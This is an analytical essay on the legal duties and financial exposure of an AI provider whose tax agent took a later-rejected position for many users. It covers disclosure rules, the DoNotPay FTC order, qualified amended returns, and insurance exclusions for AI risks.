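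American courts give little help to a taxpayer who is pursued when others in the same position are not. In *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1965), IBM obtained a refund after the IRS had exempted a competitor's computers from a tax but refused IBM the same treatment. But IBM had asked for its own ruling, and later courts have mostly limited the decision to taxpayers who did so.

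Forgiving everyone is still unfair to people who never claimed the deduction because they thought it was doubtful. They paid $500 a year more than the users, and other taxpayers make up the lost revenue. An employee who followed the IRS's 2001 letter and reported a free flight was in a similar position after the announcement six months later. The announcement did not make the miles exempt, so it gave the employee no clear ground for a refund.

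If authorities regularly forgave positions because many people had taken them, users of the largest provider would be safer than clients of a small accounting firm. The provider would then have less reason to avoid doubtful claims, and cautious users would have a reason to switch to it.

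## What a provider must tell users after a ruling

People can take a tax position and never hear that a court has rejected it. In the worked example, the million users did not choose the disputed deduction themselves, and many would not recognise it in a news report. The provider could tell them, but no general rule in American or EU law appears to require an AI provider to warn past users that a court has rejected its reading of the law. The closest duties apply to licensed professionals, companies whose products injure people, and companies that mislead their customers.

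### Lawyers and their current clients

American lawyers have a fairly clear duty to tell clients about their mistakes. The American Bar Association (ABA) described it in Formal Opinion 481, released on 17 April 2018, according to JD Supra's *ABA Explains When a Lawyer Must Tell a Client About a Mistake*. A lawyer must promptly tell a current client about a material error in the lawyer's work, whether or not the client could sue for malpractice. According to McGuireWoods' *ABA-481*, an error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude that it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or that it would reasonably make the client think about leaving even if it did no harm.

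Lawyers have no such duty to former clients. According to Mondaq's *ABA Reminds Lawyers of Their Ethical Duties When Blogging*, the ABA left each lawyer to decide whether to tell them, although there may be good business reasons to do so while the client can still avoid the harm.

Who counts as a former client is not always obvious. Someone who hires a lawyer from time to time, and reasonably expects the lawyer to be available for the next problem, may remain a current client in between. A person who has used the same tax agent every spring for three years looks much like that client, unlike someone who used the agent once and closed the account.

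Lawyers sometimes face a provider's problem on a smaller scale. A Georgia bar column, *Office of the General Counsel*, describes a hypothetical lawyer who finds a fault in a standard contract that the firm used four or five times in the past year. Under the ABA's test, the lawyer would have to consider for each client whether the fault matters and whether the relationship continues. A lawyer could do this for five clients in an afternoon, but a provider with a million users would have to use its records to answer both questions.

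None of this binds an AI provider, because the duty comes from the rules of a profession the provider doesn't belong to. If the provider employs lawyers who advise its users, those lawyers owe the duty to their own clients.

### Tax practitioners

Section 10.21 of Circular 230, the IRS's rulebook for tax practitioners, is closer to the worked example. A practitioner who knows that a client has made an error in a tax return must promptly tell the client about the error and its consequences (eCFR, *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service*). The duty applies regardless of who caused the error or whether the client paid too much or too little, according to The Tax Adviser's *Circular 230, Section 10.21, and SSTS No. 6* (2012).

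Accountants who belong to the AICPA, the main American body for certified accountants, must also recommend a correction. They may not report the error to the tax authority without the client's permission unless the law requires it. AICPA's *FAQs for Statement on Standards for Tax Services No. 6* (2025) confirms that the client decides what to do. Taxpayers have no general duty to amend a return.

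The AICPA's rule on reporting errors to clients excludes those with an insignificant effect on the client's tax. An accountant judges this by comparing the item with others on the return and considering its effect on other years. Circular 230 has no such exception, so, read literally, it would require a practitioner to report a $5 error to a multibillion-dollar company. Both rules apply to one client at a time, so some accountants could regard a $500 error as insignificant on a large return, even if the same error came to half a billion dollars across all users.

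The Tax Adviser's *Advising Clients Regarding Erroneous Tax Return Positions* (2013) gives the example of a practitioner whose software sets the limit on a mortgage-interest deduction too low, so two clients claim too little. By the time she discovers the error, one of them has moved to another preparer. She must tell the client who stayed, but it is unclear whether she must tell the one who left. The article concludes that both sets of rules seem to cover only current clients, partly because former clients can be hard to trace. It still advises telling former clients where reasonably possible. An AI provider would often find this easier, since it may still have the former user's email address.

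Circular 230 does not fit a company that only supplies software. In *Loving*, the federal courts held that the IRS could not use it to regulate people who merely prepare returns. *IRS Proposes Changes to Circular 230* (Current Federal Tax Developments, 2024) reports that the IRS has proposed to state that return preparation counts as practice before the agency when it is connected with representing a client there. An accountant who reviews returns for a provider may still have a duty to warn under the AICPA's rule. If two users have the same deduction rejected, that duty could therefore cover only the one who paid for a human review.

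An accountant who took the position from an AI model has the same duty to the client as any other accountant, but Circular 230 doesn't require the AI provider to tell the accountant that its model's reading was rejected.

According to University of Vermont (2025) course material, the IRS has also proposed classifying a practitioner's knowing failure to tell a client about an error as disreputable conduct, for which it can suspend or disbar the practitioner. The IRS published the proposal in December 2024, but the old version of section 10.21 was still in force in August 2026.

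### Whether a later ruling creates an error

These duties apply only if there was an error, and the users' position may have had good legal support when they filed. A program that set a limit too low was clearly wrong on the day of filing, but it is less clear that a return was wrong on that day if a court rejected its reasoning two years later.

The version of the AICPA's standard that The Tax Adviser examined in 2013 defined errors to include positions that no longer met the accuracy standards because of "legislation, judicial decisions, or administrative pronouncements having retroactive effect". American courts treat their reading of a statute as what it always meant, so a final ruling would normally count as such a decision. A ruling by one regional appeals court might not make a position an error everywhere, because the position could still have enough support elsewhere. An accountant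 might have had to warn an easement donor in Tennessee about a clause that remained defensible in Georgia. The AICPA reorganised its standards in 2024, and the rule on errors now appears in section 1.2 of the first statement, according to The Tax Adviser's *Understanding the updated tax ethical standards*.

Circular 230 does not define "error", and section 10.21 does not mention changes in the law. On one reading, a practitioner must warn the client because the court has now established that the return understated the tax. On the other, a client who took a well-supported position made no mistake, and the penalty rules also judge legal support as of the time of filing. The first reading seems better once a ruling is final, because the duty exists to inform clients, not to assign blame. Interest accumulates under either reading. Cadwalader's *Comments Would Limit Circular 230 Proposed Regulations*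 (2025) reports that the New York State Bar Association's tax section has asked the IRS to define "error".

If a lawyer gives careful advice on an unsettled question and a court later disagrees, the lawyer has probably not made an error in the ABA's sense. But the lawyer may still have to tell the client about the ruling if the client's matter is open. The Colorado Bar Association's *Ethical Duty of Attorney to Disclose Errors to Client* (2005) bases the duty to disclose errors on a broader duty to tell clients about significant developments, and a ruling against the client's position would surely be one.

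Time limits also affect the duty to disclose. The Tax Adviser's 2013 article argues that a practitioner may not have to disclose an error in a year that is already closed, because the client can neither correct it nor be harmed by it. If the year is about to close, the practitioner must still tell the client. In one of the article's examples, an accountant finds an error a week before the IRS's time runs out. The article suggests that the accountant recommend a correction, and explain the tax, penalties and interest the client could owe and that the deadline is near.

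### Products that cause only financial loss

Manufacturers sometimes have to warn customers about dangers that they discover after a sale. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, set out this duty in section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that influences American courts but does not bind them. A seller must warn past buyers if a reasonable seller would do so, which requires that:

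- the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property;
- it can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it;
- it can reach them with a warning that they can act on;
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

An AI provider's users have accounts, so it could often meet the second and third conditions more easily than a company that sells ladders through hardware shops. But it would not meet the first, because a user who owes back tax, interest and a penalty has suffered neither an injury nor damage to property.

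Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and product liability law generally excludes it for two reasons. Buyers and sellers can decide by contract who bears a financial loss. Financial losses can also spread to so many people that the seller could neither predict nor insure the losses. The second reason fits warnings poorly, because a warning is most valuable when a loss affects many people at once.

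A legal reading may not count as a product either. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law did not apply to the ideas and information in the book. Unlike a book, an AI agent can fill in and file a return, but a user's complaint about its reading of a statute is still about information.

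Other parts of American law sometimes cover financial loss. Someone who carelessly supplies false information to guide another person's business decisions may have to compensate them, but a provider that took a defensible position after proper research was not careless. A traditional rule also requires a party to a business deal to correct an earlier statement if it learns before the deal is complete that the statement has become misleading. If an agent approved the deduction in February and a court rejected it in March, this rule might support a warning before the user files in April, but it would do little for a return already filed the year before.

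The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears later if the software is still under its control, for example through updates. But the directive provides compensation only for death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its introductory text excludes pure economic loss and states that information is not a product. A user might therefore have a claim under the directive if a defective tax program destroyed their family photographs, but not if it cost them €500 in back tax.

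Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, and the British loan charge showed that an unexpected tax demand can cause serious distress. A user who became ill would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the illness, which would be difficult if its reading of the law was reasonable at the time.

EU consumer law also requires companies to supply updates that keep digital services in line with the contract, and to tell consumers about them. A tax program might therefore have to stop applying a reading of the law that a court has rejected. But the rule covers how the program works in the future, and does not clearly require the company to contact users about returns they have already filed.

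### The notice in the DoNotPay settlement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made one AI company, DoNotPay, write to past users of its legal service. DoNotPay had advertised itself as a "robot lawyer". The FTC accused it of making claims it could not support, and the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 14 January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and email people who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It had 180 days to do so, plus 30 days for anyone it identified later. A year after the order, it had to report on the notices under penalty of perjury. The order covered people who had since cancelled, whereas a lawyer need not tell former clients about an error. But DoNotPay did not have to look beyond information it already held to identify subscribers.

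The FTC wrote the email, which was about DoNotPay's advertising. DoNotPay had to tell customers that the FTC considered some of its claims false or unsupported, such as the claim that the service worked like a human lawyer when it generated demand letters. It also had to say that it had stopped making those claims. The email included no advice to check letters or court filings that the service had produced, so someone who had sent a faulty demand letter would have learned little about what to do next. The FTC's website describes the notice as a warning about the limitations of the service's law-related features, which makes it sound more useful than it was.

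The order binds only DoNotPay. Another provider could face a similar order if it promised correct tax returns without evidence, or if it kept advertising an answer as accurate after a court had rejected it. The FTC would have a weaker case against a provider that had always described its answers as uncertain, even if just as many users had relied on them. The order also gives regulators a model for contacting past users of an AI service. A future notice could name the affected documents and the deadline for correcting them.

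### Terms, disclaimers and liability caps

A contract could create the missing duty. A business that uses an AI agent for its tax work could negotiate a promise that the provider will report any adverse ruling on a position the agent has taken. Ordinary users get standard terms, which mostly protect the provider. In its consumer terms as of 2025, OpenAI told users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and it capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months.

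For a small tax error, the cap would matter less than the disclaimer. In the worked example, each user owes $70 in interest and perhaps a $100 penalty on top of the tax. Someone who paid $20 a month would have a cap of $240, which is enough to cover both. Someone who paid nothing could recover up to $100. But a user who had agreed not to treat the answer as professional advice would struggle to show that the company owed anything. The cap would matter far more to a business that had to repay hundreds of thousands of dollars.

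Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that such terms combine with gaps in negligence and product liability law to leave people harmed by AI with few remedies. She also objects that companies now expect consumers to supervise systems they cannot understand. That criticism applies well to legal advice, because a company that tells users to check every answer with a professional makes them responsible for spotting a doubtful position, although many used the agent because they could not do this themselves.

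Some providers promise more. Intuit's accuracy guarantee, for example, covers penalties and interest, but users can hardly claim for an error they haven't heard about.

Legislators and litigants have begun to challenge the disclaimers. A New York Senate bill, S7263, introduced for the 2025–26 session, would make companies liable for damages if their chatbots gave advice that only a licensed professional may lawfully give. Companies would still be liable if they told users that they were dealing with a machine. The bill would probably not cover ordinary tax return preparation, which does not require a law licence.

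In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman reopen a dispute she had already settled with the insurer. The claim therefore came from the user's opponent rather than from a user who had received bad advice. Neither the bill nor the lawsuit concerns a duty to warn users after an adverse ruling.

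### The case for a specific duty

The main argument for a new duty is that only the provider can readily identify the people a ruling affects. Users may not know which reading of the law the agent followed, and the tax authority may not know which returns relied on it, but the provider can search its records once for all users.

Providers also have reasons to stay silent. A warning could prompt claims under a guarantee, provide evidence for a lawsuit and attract bad publicity. Lawyers face the same temptation, but the ABA does not let them withhold information to serve their own interests, according to Legal News' *ABA issues new guidance on what a lawyer should do*. A warning could also protect the provider. An adviser who documents one can argue that any later loss resulted from the client's decision to ignore it, according to The Tax Adviser's 2013 article.

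A warning would most clearly help users who overpaid because the provider read the law cautiously. A duty to warn would give them the chance to claim a refund, a chance that TurboTax users in Oregon got only because a state employee noticed the error.

The benefit is less obvious for users who underpaid. At an audit rate of 0.36%, a user who owes $570 in tax and interest would pay about $2 on average if nobody warned them and the IRS relied on ordinary audits. A user who pays after a warning is therefore worse off financially. The average would be much higher if the IRS could find the claims by computer. Either way, the user owes the money, and professional rules do not let a practitioner keep quiet just because the client probably won't be caught. The practitioner must explain the consequences and leave the choice to the client. The warning also helps the user avoid making the same claim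 next year.

### Objections and replies

A provider can email a million users cheaply, but identifying the right million may be expensive. Suppose 10 million people have asked a general chatbot about their taxes, and 100,000 of them took the position the ruling rejected. A search of their chats finds 90% of those 100,000 but also flags 2% of everyone else. The provider would warn 90,000 people correctly and 198,000 by mistake. If one in ten of the people warned by mistake paid $200 to have a return checked, they would spend about $4 million in total. The 90,000 affected users could save about $3.2 million a year in interest by paying what they owe.

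This is a good argument against requiring general chatbots to guess who acted on an answer. It is much weaker for an agent that prepared the returns, because the provider should know what the agent claimed. The message could also name the line on the form, so most people could check it without paying anyone.

A warning sent too early could also harm users by persuading them to concede after a first defeat and miss out on a later victory like the one some easement donors won. But if the duty to warn applied only after a final ruling, the deadline for correcting a return might pass during the appeal. An early message that described the ruling, the pending appeal and the deadline would let users protect themselves without urging them to concede.

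Some people worry that warnings would incriminate users. Communications between an accountant and a client about an error in a return are generally not privileged, as The Tax Adviser explained in 2012, so the tax authority may be able to use them against the client. The New York State Bar Association has a related concern about the IRS's proposed rules, warning that advising clients to disclose errors without discussing their rights could lead them to accidentally waive their Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination.

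The danger is small for a user who filed a well-supported return in good faith, since tax crimes generally require a deliberate violation. A warning does not change what the user knew when filing, but it would count against a user who received it and claimed the deduction again the next year. A provider can limit the risk by sending the warning only to the user, stating the facts, and suggesting that anyone who may have deliberately filed a false return consult a lawyer.

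Correcting the position in future returns can also draw attention to earlier ones. The Tax Adviser (2013) calls such a change a likely "audit flag" for the earlier year. If a million users dropped the same deduction in one spring, the IRS would probably notice. But the IRS would usually know about a final ruling anyway, and a provider can't reasonably keep making a rejected claim to hide old ones.

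The objection about privacy is harder to answer. To identify affected users, a provider might have to search conversations about their income, health or divorce, and keep those conversations for years in case a court rules on something in them. The tax authority could also want the resulting list. Limiting the duty to records the provider already holds, as in the DoNotPay order, would avoid forcing companies to store more chats, but it would also let a provider escape the duty by deleting everything. Providers could keep a short record of the positions taken on each return, which would let them warn users without keeping the conversations, although that record could still identify users to someone else.

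These objections still allow a fairly narrow duty on providers whose agents prepare or file returns. Such a provider would write to the past and present users its records identify, tell them which position had failed and for which years, and let them decide whether to correct it. A provider whose chatbot had only answered a general question would have no such duty, since it usually cannot tell whether the person acted on the answer.

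## Limiting the exposure before a ruling and repairing it after

A provider has more options while lawyers still disagree about the law. If it waits for a ruling before warning its users, they will already owe the money. In the worked example, a million users could each save $500 with a deduction that the courts have a 40% chance of rejecting. The table compares what the provider's agent could do, assuming that the tax authority finds every claim.

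| Approach | Tax to repay after an adverse ruling | Expected lawful saving | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim for everyone | $500 million | $300 million | One ruling affects every user |
| Leave it out for everyone | Nothing | Nothing, unless users get refunds later | Users may overpay |
| Let users choose, and 70% claim | $350 million | $210 million | Users must judge a legal risk |
| Claim for everyone and disclose it | $500 million | $300 million | The authority learns who claimed |
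| Leave it out until an official ruling | Nothing | Depends on the answer and on refunds | Delay |
| Claim for a random 40% | $200 million | $120 million | Identical users get different returns |

### Leaving the deduction out

A cautious default removes the exposure, but users overpay if the deduction is valid. In the United States they can limit that cost by filing a protective claim, a refund request submitted before the deadline that asks the IRS to wait for the outcome of a pending court case. If the court allows the deduction, the user gets the $500 back with interest, and if it doesn't, the user owes nothing more.

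An AI agent could prepare a million protective claims cheaply, but users would have to wait years for any refund, and the IRS would have to store all the claims. The claims also depend on someone having already taken the question to court, which is unlikely if every provider leaves the deduction out.

### Letting users decide

An agent can instead explain that the point is contested and ask the user what to do. Someone who claims has a 60% chance of keeping $500 and a 40% chance of repaying it with about $70 in interest, so claiming is worth $272 on average. Most people who reason this way would claim. The worst case could therefore stay close to $500 million even if every user chose freely.

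The choice still helps individual users. Someone who could not raise $570 at short notice can decline to make the claim, and someone who claims can put the money aside. The agent could also show users the statute and cases behind the claim and record which ones they opened. That might help users under *Wells Fargo*, which requires taxpayers to have actually relied on the authorities.

If the agent asks with the box already ticked, many users will leave it ticked, and the provider will in effect have decided for them. People with savings can also take the risk more easily, so they would probably get more of the benefit.

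### Disclosing the position

American taxpayers can attach Form 8275 to a return to tell the IRS about a doubtful position. If the position fails, they still owe the full tax and interest. But disclosure can prevent a penalty for substantial understatement when the position has a reasonable basis but lacks substantial authority. The deduction in the example has a 60% chance of success, so it does not need this protection, but a weaker claim might.

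Users can also disclose a position after filing. Under the current Treasury regulation, eCFR's *§ 1.6664-2 Underpayment*, an amended return filed only to disclose a position can protect the taxpayer in the same way as one that reports more tax, if the taxpayer files it early enough. A provider that develops doubts in June about returns filed in April could therefore still help by alerting users.

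The drawback is that a million identical forms would alert the IRS to the issue and identify the people involved. This might bring the dispute to court sooner, which would be some help to users who would otherwise keep claiming, because each extra year of claims adds as much as $500 million to the total they might have to repay.

### Asking for an official ruling

A private letter ruling protects only the taxpayer who requested it, and the fee alone would exceed the $500 at stake. The provider could instead ask the IRS to publish guidance for everyone, but the IRS can decline or take years. It may well give the answer that collects more tax, as it did with supply-chain claims for the Employee Retention Credit.

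A court case would give a more independent answer. The provider may have no right to sue over its users' taxes, but it could pay a lawyer to represent one willing user. A $300,000 case would cost 30 cents per user. The lawyer would have to act in that user's interest, and the user might prefer to settle. A defeat could also expose everyone else who had already claimed.

### Giving users different answers

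If the agent claimed the deduction for a random 40% of users, the worst case would fall to $200 million, as with the varied advisers in the opening model. But the 400,000 people who claimed it would still win or lose together. The other 600,000 would each give up an average of $300, or $180 million in total.

A lottery would also be hard to defend to users. Two neighbours with identical expenses would get different tax returns because of a random number, and one of them would have received advice the provider considered worse.

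Variation makes more sense when the versions can fail separately. Suppose a provider drafts contracts and has two wordings for a clause, each with an independent 40% chance of rejection. If all its users get the same wording, there is a 40% chance that they all lose. Giving each wording to half the users lowers that chance to 16%, but raises the chance that at least half of them lose from 40% to 64%. Real wordings are seldom this independent. For example, the three easement clauses described earlier all fell under the same regulation.

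The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, by a former IRS commissioner, recommends introducing AI in phases. A firm might first let a tool summarise documents, then let it draft tax positions once the firm's checks have been tested. A phased introduction should catch invented citations and misread forms. It would be less useful for contested positions, which can pass every accuracy test and still fail in court two years later.

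For a deduction with a 60% chance of success, the best approach is probably to let users choose whether to take it, leave it out if they don't answer, and offer them a protective claim. If the legal support is weak enough to risk a penalty, omitting the deduction is safer for nearly everyone.

### Repairing the damage after a ruling

Once a court has rejected the position, the provider should stop its agents from claiming it. *Law-Following AI* suggests that future agents could track changes in the law themselves, but a central instruction would be more reliable. That instruction must cover unfinished returns, older versions of the model, and tax companies that run their own agents on it. If the ruling applies only in one region, the agent can warn users elsewhere instead of dropping the claim. The provider should also suspend routine deletion of records it needs to find past users.

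To find the affected users, the provider needs to know which model version prepared each return and what the return claimed. Suppose one version prepared 600,000 returns and claimed the deduction on 70% of them, and an update prepared another 400,000 and claimed it on 95%. That makes 800,000 affected users. If the provider searched by model version alone, it would also contact 200,000 people whose returns didn't claim the deduction.

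The provider should then rank the affected users by deadline. Those who have received a formal IRS notice come first, because their 90 days to petition the Tax Court have already started. People who filed early and can still replace their return before the due date come next. Most of the others can correct their returns later, but an IRS investigation could suddenly make that more expensive. Users whose only claims are in closed years can come last.

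Each notice should give the user's own figures, for example $500 in tax for a named year, $70 in interest so far and a possible $100 penalty. It should also state the deadline, whether anyone has appealed, and what the provider will pay. An email that tells a million people to send money to the government will look like a scam to many of them, so the provider could put the full notice in the user's account and leave payment links out of the email.

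The agent can then prepare an amended return for the user to check and sign. Removing one deduction may change other figures, such as credits that depend on income, and the user may also need to correct a state return. Paying the tax with the amended return stops further interest.

Finally, the provider should pay what it promised. If it guarantees to cover users' interest and penalties, it has good reason to act quickly. At 7% a year, $500 million accrues about $2.9 million in interest a month, and users who correct their returns too late may also incur penalties.

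### Deleted logs and users who have left

A provider that has deleted its chats may still have copies of users' returns, which show who claimed the deduction. If it has only the facts a user originally gave, it could run the old model on them again. But the model may answer differently, so the result would show only who might have claimed the deduction. The Tax Adviser's framework lists a similar danger for tax authorities, which may be unable to identify errors if they can't reconstruct what their AI systems did.

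If the provider has neither the chats nor the returns, it can publish the name of the deduction, the affected years and the line on the form so that users can check their own copies of their returns. The provider could also offer free corrections to anyone who uploads a return, whether or not they still have an account.

The provider will not be able to reach all former users. If 15% of a million users have left and it can contact 60% of them, the remaining 60,000 together owe $30 million in tax. The provider could keep its offer of a free correction open until the last affected tax year closes, because some of these people will learn of the problem only from the IRS.

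### Correcting a return before the IRS acts

A user can avoid the accuracy-related penalty by correcting a return early enough with what the Treasury regulation calls a qualified amended return. The penalty is a percentage of the underpayment, which the regulation defines as *W* − (*X* + *Y* − *Z*), where *W* is the correct tax, *X* is the tax shown on the return, *Y* is tax the IRS has already assessed or collected separately, and *Z* is any rebates.

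Suppose a user reported tax of $8,000 but owed $8,500, and *Y* and *Z* are zero. The underpayment is $500, and a 20% penalty would be $100. If the user files a qualified amended return that shows the extra $500, the regulation treats *X* as $8,500. The underpayment and the penalty both become zero. The user still owes the $500 in tax, plus interest. The rule does not protect fraudulent positions.

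The user must file the correction after the return's due date, including any extension, and before the earliest of several events. The three that matter most here are:

- the IRS first contacts the taxpayer about an examination of the return;
- the IRS first contacts someone else about an examination for promoting an abusive tax shelter, if the taxpayer claimed a benefit from that arrangement;
- the IRS serves a John Doe summons concerning a group that includes the taxpayer, about an activity from which the taxpayer claimed a tax benefit.

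Other events cover partnerships and similar entities, and transactions that the IRS has officially listed as tax avoidance.

An adverse ruling does not end the period in which users can correct their returns, and neither does an investigation into whether the provider broke the ordinary rules for return preparers. An examination for promoting tax shelters does end it, as soon as the IRS first makes contact and before anyone knows whether the provider did anything wrong. Such an examination would be more likely if the agent had sold its users a scheme than if it had misread a common deduction.

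The following timeline shows how a summons to the provider could affect its users. It assumes that each user made the claim for one year and that the provider told every user about the ruling.

| Date | Event | Effect on the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | A court rejects the deduction | Stays open |
| 15 November | The provider notifies all million users | Open, except for users the IRS has already contacted |
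| 31 January | 300,000 users have filed corrections | These users are protected |
| 1 February | The IRS serves a John Doe summons on the provider | Closes for the other 700,000 |
| 1 March | Another 200,000 users file corrections | Too late |

On 1 February the IRS may not know any user's name. If the penalty applies to all 700,000 users, together they owe another $70 million. At the same response rate, sending the notices six weeks earlier would have protected about 160,000 more people and saved them $16 million. A provider should therefore send notices in batches as it confirms each group, even if its list is incomplete.

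The summons can also affect years it does not mention. In one of the regulation's examples, the IRS asks a credit card company about people who controlled certain offshore accounts in 2001 and 2002. A customer in that group can no longer file a qualified amended return for 2003 if the original 2003 return claimed benefits from the same activity. A customer who first had such an account in 2003 is outside the group and can still file one.

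The Tax Court applied the rule to Johannes and Linda Lamprecht, Swiss citizens living in California who had left foreign income off their returns. Tax Notes' *Swiss Couple Is Liable for Accuracy-Related Penalties* (2022) reproduces the opinion. A court approved a John Doe summons for the Swiss bank UBS on 1 July 2008, and the IRS served it on 21 July. The Lamprechts filed amended returns in December 2010, a month after the IRS withdrew the summons, and paid about $2.5 million in additional tax. The Tax Court still upheld penalties of $124,294 and $376,449 because they had filed after the summons.

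The Lamprechts had hidden income, and they did not argue that their original returns had a reasonable basis. Users with a well-supported deduction could make that argument and might owe no penalty even after the window for correcting their returns had closed. Early correction matters most to users whose legal support was weak or who can't show that they relied on it.

### Why simultaneous losses are hard to insure

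An insurer can cover a million people cheaply if their losses are independent. Suppose each user has a 16% chance of losing $500, as in the opening model. The insurer then expects to pay $80 million. If the losses were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be $500 × √(1,000,000 × 0.16 × 0.84), or about $183,000, and a fund of $81 million would almost never run out.

When one ruling decides every claim, the total is either zero or $500 million. An insurer that collects the same $80 million in premiums then has a 16% chance of falling $420 million short. If investors want a 10% annual return for keeping that $420 million available, premiums rise by about $42 million, or more than half.

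Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He is more worried about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. If the provider has one policy that covers all its users, the worst case in the worked example is a single loss at the top of his range. Insurers would find it harder to manage if the same model had misled thousands of businesses, each with its own policy.

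### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately.

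In 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that they apply to general liability policies and exclude bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. A rejected tax deduction is none of these, so the exclusions probably make little difference to the users in the example.

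Errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, is more relevant. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies extends to breaches of legal duties in the use of AI. An accountant whose policy has this exclusion might have to pay a client's claim alone if they took a position from a model and it was later rejected.

Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use the exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but insurers can file an exclusion without using it. AIG adopts the standard forms automatically, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The insurance broker Marsh has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions. Jones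 Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) points out that many older policies don't mention AI and may still pay.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors, but the amounts are small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million, which would cover most of the $70 million in interest in the worked example but only a tenth of the tax. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, so a provider that updated its model during the filing season could lose its cover. Insurers often set their terms by testing how frequently a model makes mistakes, but such tests can't show whether a court will reject a reading that competent lawyers consider sound.

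### What a provider could pay itself

The largest AI companies could cover a $500 million loss with their own money. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing. The loss would be about 0.4% of that cash. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell new shares for another $56 billion to $62.5 billion before costs.

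Much of this money has other uses. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that at the end of September the company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so $500 million is less than three days' sales, but the company also had an operating loss of $567 million. It could survive one failed deduction, but several large ones over three open tax years would be harder to absorb.

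Anthropic warns investors that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A provider that can afford to pay may still owe its users very little. Under a guarantee like Intuit's, users still pay the tax themselves, and a provider that had disclaimed tax advice might pay nothing.

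Users of a small company are in an even weaker position. A start-up with $20 million in the bank could run a tax agent on a larger company's model and promise to cover interest and penalties for a million people. One ruling against the agent's reading of the law would bankrupt the start-up. Its users could then try to claim from the company that built the model, but The Tax Adviser's framework describes the division of responsibility between a preparer and its AI vendor as legally unclear.
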